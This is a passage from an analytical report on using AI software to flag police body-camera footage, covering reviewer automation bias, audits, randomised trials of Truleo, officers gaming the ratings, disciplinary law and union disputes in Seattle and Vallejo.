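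These studies found different levels of deference to machines, perhaps because their tasks differed. The radiologists faced a difficult visual judgement and saw the suggestion alongside the image. The Dutch participants could weigh the advice against written information that contradicted it. A supervisor judging an officer's tone is much like the radiologists, while one checking whether a stop report exists can find out without relying on the AI. Departments should therefore expect more automation bias for flags about tone than for flags about missing forms.

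Selective adherence may be the greater risk in a police command. A sergeant could uphold a doubtful flag against an officer with a bad reputation and dismiss a sound one against a trusted colleague. A department could test for this by comparing how often reviewers uphold similarly scored flags against different groups of officers, then having outsiders judge the same recordings. Without the outside judgement, a difference in those rates might only mean that one group's flags were more accurate.

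### When most flags are false

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may become worse at recognising the exceptions. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), by Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, reports a similar tendency.

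Ranking should reduce this effect compared with random review, but at a hit rate of 8%, like the illustrative tool's, viewers might still start expecting to find nothing.

People can also respond to rarity in the opposite way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed volunteers dots that ranged from blue to purple. As blue dots became less common, people started calling purple dots blue. The researchers found similar shifts when volunteers judged whether faces looked threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. A reviewer of footage might likewise start calling a brusque officer disrespectful once serious disrespect became rare.

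The first effect seems more likely for events that a tired viewer can overlook, such as a brief frisk at the edge of the frame. The second seems more likely when the reviewer must decide what counts as a violation. Nobody has shown which effect would be stronger in body-camera review. To find out, a department would have to measure both its missed violations and its unjustified findings.

### How people judge video

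Reviewers might also misjudge a recording for reasons unrelated to the flag. In *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016), Caruso, Burns and Converse showed people surveillance footage of a murder or replays of violent contact in American football. Across four experiments with 1,610 participants, those who watched in slow motion judged the act more intentional, partly because they felt the person had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had passed.

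Four further experiments with 2,737 participants found that showing people the footage at both regular speed and in slow motion reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A reviewer may need slow motion to see whether an officer's hand entered a pocket, but it is a poor way to judge whether the officer meant to strike someone or had time to choose differently.

Camera position also affects how people judge an officer's actions. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments, with 2,119 participants, comparing recordings of the same incidents from body cameras and dashboard cameras. People judged the officer's actions less intentional when they watched the body-camera version, partly because it shows little of the wearer's body. The experiments do not establish which view gives the more accurate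 impression, but body-camera footage may make reviewers more lenient towards the officer who recorded it.

People also bring their own attitudes to a recording. The US Supreme Court relied heavily on dashboard footage in *Scott v. Harris* (2007), a case about a police officer who rammed a fleeing driver's car. It held that no reasonable jury could accept the driver's account of the chase. Kahan, Hoffman and Braman showed the video to 1,350 Americans for *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009). Most agreed with the Court about the danger, but views differed by race, income, and political and cultural outlook. Black participants, for example, tended to be more sympathetic to the driver.

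Paying closer attention to the officer may widen differences between reviewers' judgments. In *Justice is not blind* (2014), Granot, Balcetis and colleagues measured how strongly people identified with police, then tracked their eyes as they watched altercations between officers and civilians. Among people who looked at the officer often, those who identified less with police favoured harsher punishment. Identification made little difference among people who looked at the officer less. Telling a biased reviewer to watch the officer more closely may therefore make the bias worse.

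The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public, not trained supervisors, and no study varied clip length. The experiments still give reasons for caution about short flagged clips, because software that takes a reviewer straight to the most confrontational 30 seconds encourages replaying and slowing the footage.

In a sensible procedure, the reviewer would first watch the recording at normal speed and write down an initial judgement, then use slow motion only to answer a specific physical question, such as which officer made contact first. The camera-position results are another reason to watch every available view before judging intent. When tone or force is disputed, reviewers with different attitudes to police should judge the footage separately before discussing it.

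### Auditing the reviewers

The most direct way to find careless approvals is to have someone else judge a sample of the same recordings. New York's experience suggests that this can improve audits. QAS once found far higher rates of lawful stops, frisks and searches than the Monitor did, but Denerstein reports that their results became much closer after the two teams worked together to improve the internal audits. There was no comparison group, so other pressure on the department may have contributed.

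The same approach has been less successful with supervisors, who still approved stops far more often than the Monitor did after repeated audits. Working with the Monitor helped QAS do its job, which was to produce accurate audits. The audits identified the problem with supervisors' reviews, but supervisors who approved unlawful stops usually faced only more instruction.

Small audits are also unreliable for judging one supervisor. Suppose an auditor re-examines 20 randomly chosen stops approved by a sergeant, and 10% of the stops the sergeant approves are unlawful. The chance that the audit finds none is

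0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

About one in eight such sergeants would receive a clean report. A department could combine several months of results or start with the unit's overall record before judging an individual.

How recordings are selected for an audit also affects the results. The NYPD Monitor audits a fixed number of recordings from each category, and 26% of the stops in its 2025 sample had no report. The estimate fell to 18% after the team weighted the categories by how common they were across the city. If an audit includes extra flagged recordings, the department would need to make a similar correction before using it to estimate reviewers' overall error rate.

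Departments can also measure how much reviewers agree and how reviewers' own outlooks affect their judgments. *Systematic Social Observation of Police-Citizen Encounters* (2025) examined both in a study of body-camera footage from 2,071 encounters in Albany, New York. High agreement would not show that reviewers are accurate, because supervisors who approved everything would agree perfectly.

### Written reasons and judging before seeing the flag

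Requiring reviewers to give reasons could make them examine the evidence more carefully. In a flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. A police department that holds supervisors accountable for how quickly they clear flags shouldn't expect the same benefit.

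New York also shows how such a rule can fail. Officers there must already explain in writing why they stopped someone, and the Monitor's team keeps finding the same stock phrases. Supervisors could easily write one paragraph and reuse it for every approval. It would be harder for them to complete the form without watching the recording if it required the timestamp when detention began and the facts the officer knew by then.

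Reviewers should have to explain their decision whether they accept or reject a flag. If only rejections require an explanation, a busy reviewer can save time by upholding false flags, and if only findings against an officer require one, the reviewer can save time by clearing everyone. For routine false alarms, a one-line reason would be enough.

The timing of the AI's advice may matter more than the length of its explanation. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support reduced accuracy, particularly when participants saw it before making their own judgement. A footage tool could therefore hide its score and reasons until the reviewer has recorded a provisional finding.

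Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a similar step, among other measures, with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Designs that made people think before relying on an AI system reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but participants liked them less. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so it is only loosely comparable to police review. Hiding the score from police reviewers would achieve less if their queue contained only flagged recordings.

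### Planted test cases

Airport security offers another way to check reviewers. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and screeners then learn whether they caught the false threat. Managers can use the results to measure performance, and screeners see more targets than they would in ordinary luggage.

Some experimental evidence supports the second benefit. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that several interventions failed to reduce misses, but brief bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback reduced them when people returned to searching for rare targets.

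A police department could test its supervisors by planting old recordings for which experts had already agreed on the correct finding. New York might be able to use the encounters that the retired judges reviewed, especially those on which the first two judges agreed. Suppose each supervisor received 20 planted recordings a year, half of them showing unlawful stops. A supervisor who approved everything would miss all ten violations, and one who upheld every flag would wrongly find against all ten lawful stops. This would be a much clearer test than waiting for a random audit to find two bad approvals.

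The planted recordings would need to resemble current work, or supervisors would recognise them and be careful only then. They should come from closed cases in other precincts, so that nobody knew the officers or could punish them again. But a sergeant may judge a stranger correctly and still protect a member of the team, so recordings of unfamiliar officers can measure knowledge and attention better than loyalty. No published trial appears to have tested planted recordings in body-camera review.

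### Review outside the command

The New York figures are the strongest support for sending flags to someone outside the officer's command, since QAS identifies far more unlawful encounters than first-line supervisors do. But QAS auditors also have specialist training and more experience with the legal test, so the figures don't isolate the effect of independence. An untrained sergeant moved to headquarters would not necessarily identify as many.

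Outside reviewers can judge only the encounters that reach them. Denerstein reports that QAS did not audit any stops by the NYPD's citywide Community Response Team from March 2023 to March 2026. In September 2025, the department moved the borough-based response teams under the same central command, and QAS stopped auditing their stops too, leaving no response team audited for about six months. These officers make many self-initiated stops, the kind that most often break the law. Software that scanned all footage could help expose such a gap if the department checked that every unit's recordings were included.

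Outside reviewers also need a way to make police act on their findings. Commands rejected or took no action on two in five of the unlawful stops that QAS sent them in the first half of 2025. The NYC Comptroller's *Audit on the Timeliness of Civilian Complaint Review Board's Investigations* found that Police Commissioner Edward Caban imposed the level of discipline the board recommended in only 22.9% of the cases it had substantiated. A department that moves the judgement to a better reviewer but leaves the response to the same command should at least require the command to answer each finding by a deadline and let someone outside the command settle disputes.

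## Does flagging with human follow-up change how officers behave?

Careful review helps the public only if officers then behave better. Cameras alone have had mixed results, though departments hoped they would improve behaviour. Mustafa and Husain cite a randomised trial in which officers were about half as likely to use force on shifts with cameras, and a London trial in which teams with cameras drew 33% fewer allegations per officer. But *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) found no meaningful effect on complaints or use of force when comparing officers with and without cameras among 2,224 police in Washington, D.C.

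Officers may ignore the camera if they know hardly anyone watches the footage. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, a study of Truleo in Arizona, treats officers' belief that someone will review the footage as a precondition for cameras to improve their conduct. Software that scans every recording could create that belief.

### The trials in Aurora and Richland County

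*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports two randomised trials of Truleo. One followed 220 officers in Aurora, Colorado, over the last six months of 2023, and the other followed 180 deputies in Richland County, South Carolina. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

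The Aurora trial had three groups of officers. The control group received no feedback from Truleo, the second group could look up their own results, and the third heard about their results from a supervisor. New Hampshire Public Radio reported that Richland also had a control group.

Truleo said in a press release that Aurora's officers had reduced unprofessional behaviour by nearly 60% and that Richland's deputies had increased professional behaviour by 82%. The Aurora figure is rounded up from a 57% fall in the researchers' early summary of the results. That summary also reports falls of 48% among officers who checked their own results and 67% among those who heard from a supervisor. The midpoint of these is 57.5%, so the 57% figure probably excludes the control group, although the press release refers to all 220 officers.

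The Aurora percentages are changes from officers' own earlier rate. The department was under a consent decree, a binding agreement to carry out reforms under outside oversight, so the control group may have improved too. If the control group's rate had fallen by 30%, the officers who checked their own results would have ended the trial only 26% below that group. Adams and colleagues describe the reduction in Aurora as statistically significant, so department-wide improvement probably doesn't explain all of it. They call the two agencies' findings "mixed but positive", which is more cautious than the press release's claim of a drastic improvement.

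The press release gives no absolute rates or margins of error. A 57% fall could mean that unprofessional incidents dropped from 20 per 1,000 recordings to about 9, or from 2 to about 1. The first drop would make a noticeable difference to the public, while the second would mean about one fewer incident per 1,000 recordings.

The comparison between the two feedback groups is the most relevant to human follow-up. If both started at the same rate, officers who heard from a supervisor ended with about 37% fewer unprofessional incidents than those who checked their own results. This suggests that talking with a supervisor improves behavior more than the software's feedback alone. But each group had only about 73 of the 220 officers, so a few who swear constantly could account for much of the difference.

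Aurora's officers had fewer bad interactions, while Richland's deputies had more very good ones. In the press release, Adams said that AI review could "raise the floor" in a department undergoing major change and "raise the ceiling" in a stable one. This is plausible, since a department that already behaves well has less misconduct to remove. But the agencies also differed in leadership and type of work, and researchers who look at two outcomes in two agencies have four chances to find an improvement.

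Arnold Ventures, a foundation, appears to have funded this project. Its *Grant Recipient* page lists $357,727 for Alpert's team in 2024 and 2025 to test automated footage review in a municipal police department and a sheriff's office. The description fits this project, although it names neither Truleo nor the agencies. Arnold Ventures also gave $501,238 for the Arizona research and supported *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*. Much of the outside research on Truleo therefore depends on one funder, though that funder doesn't sell the software. Aurora's interim chief, Art Acevedo, had once advised Truleo and said he gave up his investment before joining the department.

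### Software that measures its own effect

In Aurora, Truleo prompted the change and almost certainly measured it too. The analysis covered 124,443 videos, far too many to score by hand, and its outcomes match the product's categories. The software rated only officers' words, not their tone or use of force. An officer who learned which words lowered the rating could raise it by avoiding them, while treating people just as badly in other ways.

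Drivers are still better off when officers don't insult them, whatever the officers' motive. But the improvement in language can't show whether officers also made fewer unlawful stops or used less force.

Poor transcription is another problem, and a city spokesman cited it as a reason for not renewing Aurora's contract. Errors that are equally common in every group mostly make a real effect harder to detect, and would not create a false one by themselves. Transcription errors could create a false effect if feedback changed the recordings, for example by leading officers to speak more clearly near the microphone.

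Human coders could check a sample of recordings without knowing which group each officer was in, since software and human coders can find different effects in the same footage. *Artificial intelligence in police research* gives an example. Its researchers had run a randomised trial of de-escalation training in Virginia Beach, where human coders found that trained officers repeated commands less often and were more likely to try to start a personal conversation. The researchers then gave the same footage to TrustStat, which detected neither change but gave trained officers higher scores for respect, calm and tone.

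Both methods therefore suggested that the training worked, but they differed on what had improved. The strongest correlation reported between the two was −0.38, between repeated commands and the software's respect score, so one measure accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other. Polis Solutions, which makes TrustStat and provided the training, declined to explain how it calculates the scores. Because TrustStat scored old footage, the officers had no chance to adapt to it. Aurora's officers did, which could make their scores a worse guide to conduct.

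In the Arizona trial, researchers randomly assigned officers in the Apache Junction and Casa Grande police departments to work with or without Truleo for six months. Officers with Truleo were more likely to receive a "High Professionalism" rating, but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial also measured use of force, which doesn't depend on Truleo's ratings. Force fell significantly in Apache Junction and in some analyses that combined the departments, though the combined results were sensitive to corrections for the number of comparisons. Less force would matter more than better ratings, so the possible effect on force deserves a larger trial.

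### Brooklyn South

The South Carolina researchers studied feedback, a mild consequence. In New York, the Patrol Services Bureau's reviews of Brooklyn South offer some evidence on what happens when commanders impose stronger ones. People chose the footage reviewed, without AI flags. Denerstein describes four meetings in her February 2026 letter to the court.

| Meeting | Footage from | Result of the review | Commands' response |
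|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2024 | 30 September to 27 October 2024 | Missing stop reports and consent forms | Insufficient, with one member removed from a special team |
| 28 January 2025 | 9 December 2024 to 5 January 2025 | Similar failures | Instruction, sometimes with retraining |
| 5 March 2025 | 27 January to 23 February 2025 | Two encounters (1%) without a required form | Command discipline, removals and one special team disbanded |
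| 6 January 2026 | Not stated | Repeat failures | Commands again failed to discipline those responsible |

A sergeant's case from the second meeting shows how weak the early responses were. The department had removed him as supervisor of a Public Safety Team, partly because of several undocumented stops. He kept working with the team and then failed to document a stop of three people. His command gave him only a negative feedback entry, which did not satisfy the Chief of Department.

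Reviewers found the failures before both of the first two meetings, so finding them was evidently not enough to end them. The big improvement coincided with stronger consequences, and the problem returned when commands stopped imposing them. Denerstein concludes that the NYPD can correct unlawful stops if it makes the effort.

The case is still weak evidence that the consequences caused the improvement. Several things changed at once, including the amount of attention from borough leaders. The footage for the March meeting begins the day before the January meeting, so officers may have reacted to a second recall before anyone faced discipline. Denerstein doesn't say which came first. Two failures at a rate of 1% imply that the review covered only about 200 encounters. She gives no percentage for the earlier reviews, so the size of the fall is unknown.

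There was also no comparison command. The department chose Brooklyn South for further review because it was doing badly, and a unit picked at a low point often improves somewhat without help. A better test would start automatic discipline for repeat failures in randomly chosen commands and extend it to the others later. Outside reviewers would check random samples of footage from every command.

A study of individual officers in Chicago gives some support to the idea that consequences change behavior. Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach, whose work appears in Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*, found strong evidence that officers commit less misconduct after investigators sustain an allegation against them. They found no sign that moves to desk duty explained the drop, and they think officers were partly worried about promotion, pay and desirable assignments. If so, a sustained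 allegation may deter misconduct even without a formal penalty, as long as it affects the officer's career.

In New York, audit findings often have little effect on how officers behave, because commands rarely penalise anyone for the violations that auditors identify. Denerstein also found that the department had removed some officers and supervisors from specialised teams and later returned them, and the same problems came back.

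### Early intervention programmes

The NYPD's early intervention program is meant to change behaviour without discipline. In May 2025 the department revised it after advice from the Monitor. The committee had rushed through too many officers at its monthly meetings, so it now discusses five to ten at each. A supervisor is also supposed to take responsibility for each officer during the intervention.

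Denerstein still thinks the program is not enough to reduce unlawful behaviour. At several meetings her team attended, the officer had no mentor, or the department had put little thought into choosing a supervisor. Some officers with multiple civilian complaints went to training repeatedly without improving, and the system failed to flag others early. The committee also hasn't defined what would count as success.

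The Monitor did not run a controlled trial, but the lack of visible improvement is still informative because a simple before-and-after comparison should make the program look better than it is. Officers enter the program after crossing a threshold, often after an unusually bad period, so their records would tend to improve somewhat even if the program did nothing.

Good recent evidence on similar programs elsewhere is scarce. The Chicago study is useful, but it covers officers with sustained allegations, and early intervention is supposed to help before a case gets that far. New York's program often did little for the officers it flagged, so its record is better evidence about weak follow-up than about whether early intervention can work. Footage software could give the committee earlier warnings, but the program would still lack mentors.

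### Evading the software

The software can't score an outburst if the officer mutes the camera before swearing. If officers have ten outbursts a month and start muting four of them, the software will count 40% fewer even though the total hasn't changed. A trial should therefore compare how much usable audio the groups produce, as well as their ratings.

No published data so far appear to show officers muting or switching off cameras in response to AI review, so this remains a fear. Missing footage can also have innocent causes. ABC15 reported on a violent arrest in Phoenix during which all the officers' cameras fell off, and quoted the criminologist Eric Piza, whose research found that cameras in a large New Jersey department often fell off when officers used force. Neither example shows that officers removed the cameras deliberately.

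Officers could also learn to recite whatever raises their score. Truleo's highest rating requires them to explain themselves before actions such as frisking someone or issuing a citation. The 82% increase in Richland could reflect real explanations, a memorised sentence or both. Even a memorised explanation can help the person hearing it if it is true. Reviewers could check a sample to see whether the reasons officers gave fit what was happening.

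The stock phrases in NYPD stop reports show that officers repeat wording that satisfies a reviewer, though those are written reports and no AI is involved. Jorgensen and colleagues raised a related concern with their workshop participants, that officers might follow the rules strictly even when a situation calls for flexibility. Nobody appears to have measured this either.

Commanders can also concentrate on whatever is easiest to check. Denerstein criticises the NYPD commands' oversight plans for focusing too much on things such as switching on cameras and filing forms on time. In the Monitor's audits, the share of stops with a report rose from 61% in 2024 to 71% in 2025, while the share of reported stops that were lawful was 91% in the third quarter of 2024 and 89% in the first half of 2025. More complete paperwork is an improvement, but it doesn't mean officers are making better stops.

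*Body-worn camera footage analysis of use-of-force encounters* (2026) examines why officers used force more often when their cameras carried a visual warning. These officers had more opportunities to use procedural justice, meaning fair and respectful treatment, but failed to take them. Software that works in the background may not have the same effect, because civilians can see a warning on a camera and may react to it.

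### Avoiding discretionary work

Officers who fear flags may avoid optional stops and arrests. There is some evidence that cameras alone have this effect. In a 2025 study of many US agencies, summarised in Georgetown University's *Technology & Justice*, Headley, Baker and Kang linked cameras to fewer arrests of Black people, particularly for alcohol-related offences, where officers have a lot of discretion. They found no comparable fall for more serious crimes.

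Other results suggest that oversight does not make officers less active. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, a US Justice Department guide to research, rates an Australian camera programme as effective at increasing field interviews. In Chicago, Rozema and Schanzenbach found no evidence that officers disengaged from policing after a sustained allegation. The Arizona researchers compared stops, arrests and citations between officers with and without Truleo. They mention no decline in their summary, although a trial in two departments could easily miss a modest one.

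Less discretionary work can be a good result if officers give up mainly the stops with the weakest grounds. In New York, nearly half of reported stops begin solely with an officer's own observations, and the Monitor judged 21% of these unlawful in the first half of 2025, compared with 3% of stops that followed a radio call. If officers cut self-initiated stops at random, about four of every five they gave up would have been lawful. A department can tell whether officers are giving up mainly the weak stops only by having people judge random samples of stops from before and after it introduces the tool, and tracking the number of lawful stops as well as the total.

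## What must happen before a flag can lead to discipline?

In the United States, a software flag has no formal standing in police discipline. It can give someone a reason to open a case, but the department must still prove misconduct with other evidence and follow the same procedure as in any other case. The rules come from the Constitution, state law and union contracts, so an officer's rights depend a good deal on where the officer works.

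### From flag to arbitration

Suppose software flags a recording that an officer labelled as a casual conversation. The transcript contains "you don't mind" and "got the wrong", two of the phrases the New York classifier associated with undocumented stops. The table shows what would happen to the recording in a department whose union contract allows arbitration.

| Step | What the flag can show | What a person must establish |
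|---|---|---|
| Preliminary review | The words resemble those in known stops | The recording shows a possible violation of a particular rule |
| Formal complaint | Why someone looked at the recording | What the officer did, when, and which rule it may have broken |
| Notice | How the case began | Enough detail for the officer to answer the allegation |
| Compelled interview | Which moments to ask about | What the officer knew and intended |
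| Finding | Nothing that the recording doesn't show better | The violation probably happened |
| Penalty | Nothing | How serious it was, and whether there were earlier findings |
| Appeal or arbitration | Whether the department chose cases fairly | The evidence, procedure and penalty meet the contract's standard |

At the preliminary review, a sergeant may settle a minor matter with a few minutes of advice. Many states regulate more formal steps through an officers' bill of rights, a statute on how departments may investigate their police. Maryland passed one of the first in the 1970s and repealed it in 2021. California's is still in force, and its interrogation rules exempt routine counselling and informal verbal admonishment. That exemption is harder to rely on once the sergeant suspects something serious enough to punish. The sergeant should then refer the case before asking even a coaching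 question such as "Why did you stop him?", because the answer could become evidence.

Someone with authority must then open a case. Flagged encounters often have no complainant, so the investigator may have to find the person the officer stopped, who could be the only other witness. There may also be a deadline. In California, a department generally must complete its investigation and notify the officer of proposed discipline within one year after a person authorised to start an investigation discovers the allegation. An unread flag probably doesn't start that year, because the software isn't a person with that authority. But an officer could argue that a department that pays for alerts and ignores them should have known about the allegation sooner.

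California also requires the department to tell the officer the nature of the investigation before an interview. An officer would learn almost nothing from a notice that read "High-risk event, score 0.62." A useful notice would give the date and place and state that the officer may have detained a man without filing a stop report.

The rules for the interview come partly from *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), in which investigators told officers suspected of fixing traffic tickets to answer questions or lose their jobs. The US Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use the answers against them. A department can still order officers to answer questions about their work, and discipline them for refusing, as long as it doesn't make them give up that protection. If a flagged recording might show an assault, the department should keep the compelled answers away from criminal investigators.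 The recording existed before the interview, so *Garrity* does not prevent prosecutors from using it.

To make a finding, a department usually needs a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the misconduct is more likely than not. A score of 60% might seem to meet this standard, but it doesn't. About half of the encounters used to train the New York classifier were stops. If only 3% of the department's recordings show a stop, and the words are equally informative there, the odds behind the same score are

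(0.60 ÷ 0.40) × (0.03 ÷ 0.97) ≈ 0.046

which is a probability of about 4%. Even a properly calibrated 60% would describe recordings with similar language, while the department has to prove what happened in this one. The reviewer needs to work out from the video, the paperwork and the interviews whether a reasonable person would have felt free to leave.

Some departments may also need evidence besides the video. In Police Magazine's *Union Approves LAPD's Body Camera Policy* (2015), the president of the Los Angeles police union said the city's policy was clear that recordings offer a limited perspective and should not be the sole evidence.

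Before dismissing an officer, most departments must hold the hearing that the Supreme Court required in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). James Loudermill was a school security guard who lost his job for denying on his application that he had a felony conviction. He said he had thought the conviction was a misdemeanour, but his employer dismissed him without giving him a chance to explain. The Court held that public employees with a legal right to keep their jobs must receive notice of the charges, an explanation of the employer's evidence and an opportunity to respond. The hearing can be short if a fuller one follows. Probationary officers usually lack this protection because the department can dismiss them without cause.

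*Loudermill* doesn't clearly entitle an officer to be told about the software. If the department relies only on the video, it can explain its evidence without mentioning the flag. If it also cites a low professionalism score or a high number of flags, it should have to explain those. Counting unreviewed flags as a history of misconduct would be unfair in any case, since many will be false.

Under many union contracts, the officer can then take the penalty to an arbitrator, whom the union and the employer usually choose together. The employer normally has to show just cause. Many arbitrators use seven questions that one of them, Carroll Daugherty, set out in 1966:

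- Did the employer warn employees about the rule and the possible penalty?
- Was the rule reasonable?
- Did the employer investigate before punishing anyone?
- Was the investigation fair?
- Did it produce substantial evidence?
- Did the employer treat everyone equally?
- Was the penalty proportionate?

A department with a clear recording could still lose on several of these. A sergeant who upheld the flag after watching 30 seconds of footage did not investigate fairly, and an officer who had never seen anyone punished for the same mistake could claim unequal treatment.

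Contracts can also raise the standard of proof. According to Axios' *Seattle police contract leaves accountability gaps* (2026), a 2017 city law set the same burden of proof for all police misconduct, but the 2018 contract introduced an "elevated standard of review" for cases that could end in dismissal. A fired officer can win the job back in private arbitration, which may take years. The city tried to change the appeal process in its latest negotiations but reached an impasse, though it settled the rest of the contract in October 2025 (Seattle Mayor's Office, 2025). Under such a contract, an ambiguous recording might support retraining but not dismissal.

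In New York City, by contrast, the police commissioner makes the final decision on discipline, and an officer who disagrees generally has to challenge it in state court. The state's highest court held in 2006 that the city may not bargain over police discipline.

### The disputes in Seattle and Vallejo

In both cities, the union objected to AI review before any reported case had tested whether a flag could support discipline. Seattle's police department started using Truleo in 2021. The Spokesman-Review reported that the city council had refused to fund the programme, so the department paid $220,500 from a discretionary fund. Open Vallejo's *Seattle police ended body camera analysis* (2023) describes records showing that in December 2022 the department planned to renew the contract for two years.

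On 23 January 2023, a Seattle officer driving at 74 mph in a 25 mph zone hit and killed Jaahnavi Kandula, a 23-year-old student. Daniel Auderer, vice president of the Seattle Police Officers Guild, gave the driver a routine sobriety test. He then phoned Mike Solan, the union's president, and his own body camera recorded him laughing about Kandula's death. Truleo's software could have flagged the call, because it labels videos as a risk if they contain certain words, including "dead".

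Less than two weeks after the call, Solan learned that the department was using Truleo and complained to the police chief, Adrian Diaz. Solan said the department ended the contract that day. According to the records, the formal cancellation came on 7 February.

The timing is only weak evidence that the union was trying to hide the call. Auderer later said he hadn't known that his camera had recorded it, and the union had other reasons to object to the software. The recording came out anyway, after a department employee found it during routine work and reported it up the chain of command.

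Solan told GeekWire that the city had never bargained with the union over the software and that using it broke the contract's rules on accountability. He said officers also didn't know that an outside company was analysing their words and rating them for things like sarcasm and tone of voice. He was willing to negotiate, but said "if you're gonna tie it to discipline, then officers need to know about it." The union also objected that the department was reviewing footage proactively instead of responding to specific complaints, according to the radio host Rantz (2023), in *Cops livid after Seattle Police Department 'spied' on them with AI*.

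The department said the project was a limited pilot that it stopped because of reactions to news coverage, including the American Civil Liberties Union's concerns about civilians' privacy. It still thought the technology was promising. Anthony Tassone, Truleo's chief executive, said he had heard that the union reacted badly to the renewal. Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023) suggests that the union's objections may have mattered more than the privacy concerns.

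Open Vallejo reported that Vallejo's police chief, Shawny Williams, hired Truleo in 2021, and that the officers' union passed a vote of no confidence in him as the work began. On 28 January 2022, the union's lawyers sent him a grievance and a cease-and-desist notice over the city's "unilateral implementation" of the software. Williams offered to meet the union to discuss it, but the opposition continued.

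His deputy, Jason Ta, who oversaw the project, did not answer Truleo's emails for more than a month that autumn. In late October a company representative reminded him that supervisors had not yet reviewed some "risk events", which could include unprofessional conduct, force or policy violations. Ta replied that he would look soon. He became interim chief within a week and cancelled the contract about a month later.

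A Truleo employee told a civil rights lawyer that Ta cancelled because the software had begun to reveal unprofessional behaviour and people in the department pushed back. The company had just lost a customer, so its employee had a stake in this explanation, but the emails confirm that flags were waiting for review. Tassone blamed both departments for not meeting with their unions to explain how the software could help with coaching and recognise good work.

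The unions' objection to secrecy is stronger than their objection to proactive review. Officers need to know what the department monitors and what it might punish. But without proactive review, supervisors would look only at footage that drew a complaint and would miss most undocumented stops. Seattle had also bypassed its elected council's funding decision. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* recommends democratic authorisation before a department deploys such software. That step would have revealed Seattle's plan to both the union and the public.

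Other unions have secured limits in advance. A new contract in Long Beach, California, bars the police department from using AI to evaluate or discipline officers, including by flagging possible misconduct in body-camera footage. The union asked for the provision, according to the Long Beach Post's *Long Beach police don't want AI evaluating their work*. ProPublica reported in early 2024 that Philadelphia police policy barred discipline based on spot checks of video, whether or not the department used AI. The former head of the city's civilian oversight body said the police union had pushed for the rule. His organisation urged the department to drop it, and he argued that limiting supervisors this way was worse than not requiring them to use the cameras at all.

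### What a department has to bargain over

American labour law often separates an employer's decision to adopt a technology from the effects on its workers. An employer may be free to buy cameras without the union's agreement but still have to bargain over how it uses the recordings. Each state has its own rules for public employees, and no leading decision yet covers AI review of police footage. *Public Safety Worker Privacy Rights*, a set of training slides on labour law, concludes that using AI to evaluate employees is "probably" negotiable but calls the law "quite sparse".

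The closest ruling on audits is the New Hampshire Public Employee Labor Relations Board's *New Hampshire Troopers Association v. NH Dept. of Safety* (2024). The state police introduced body cameras in 2022, and the union asked for extra leave because of the effects on troopers' work, including random performance audits of footage that could lead to discipline. The board held that the state could adopt the cameras without bargaining but had to bargain over their effects.

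The board found that the state had broken the law, because only the governor had authority to answer the union's proposal and there was no evidence that he ever did. Unnamed "decision makers" in his office had rejected it. Although the union won, the board ordered no further remedy because the union could have raised the proposal again in its regular contract talks but chose not to.

A Chicago case gives another reason to treat AI review as a subject for labor bargaining. In January 2018 an administrative law judge ruled against the city for expanding its use of body cameras beyond an agreed pilot. According to the law firm Ancel Glink (2018), she reasoned that recording more of an officer's working time created more opportunities for discipline. The same argument applies to AI review. If supervisors once watched one recording in a thousand and software now scans them all, an officer is much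 more likely to face discipline for the same conduct.

A city could reply that the rules haven't changed and that officers have no right to escape detection, and some decisions favour employers. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Board rules on body cameras* (2016) reported that Hawaii's labour board found Kauai County had no duty to bargain over its body cameras or the rules for using them. The board relied on the wording of the existing contract, so the ruling may not help a city with a different one. Ballotpedia's *Bargaining in Blue* (2024) describes a Milwaukee case in which a judge let the city keep a policy of releasing footage after critical incidents, because the union had not properly shown that the policy broke bargaining rules. But that policy concerned public access, and an audit that can lead to discipline affects officers' working conditions more directly.

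Arbitrators do not seem to have ruled publicly on discipline that began with an AI flag. The nearest precedent may be a 2007 decision by the National Labor Relations Board, which covers private employers. Anheuser-Busch had installed hidden cameras at its St. Louis brewery without bargaining and disciplined workers for what the cameras recorded. The Board held that the company's failure to bargain did not entitle those workers to have their discipline reversed. State boards can decide differently for police, but a department might likewise have to bargain over its software and still be able to discipline an officer for a violation it had already found.

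A sensible agreement would settle who can see the flags, what officers learn about them and which violations can lead to discipline. It could allow only coaching for minor rudeness but permit discipline for unlawful force. Long Beach's ban avoids arguments over these details, but it prevents supervisors from using software to find serious misconduct. The people whom officers stop take no part in the negotiations, so the city should publish the proposed terms before it agrees to them.

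### Laws on automated employment decisions

Most laws on automated decisions aim to stop an employer from punishing someone without real human involvement. Having a person decide after the AI flags footage will often satisfy these laws, but they differ in how much that person has to do.

| Law | Is a human decision after a flag enough? | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 947, from July 2027 | Yes, if the person can corroborate any output on which the department primarily relies | Check the data behind the output or other evidence |
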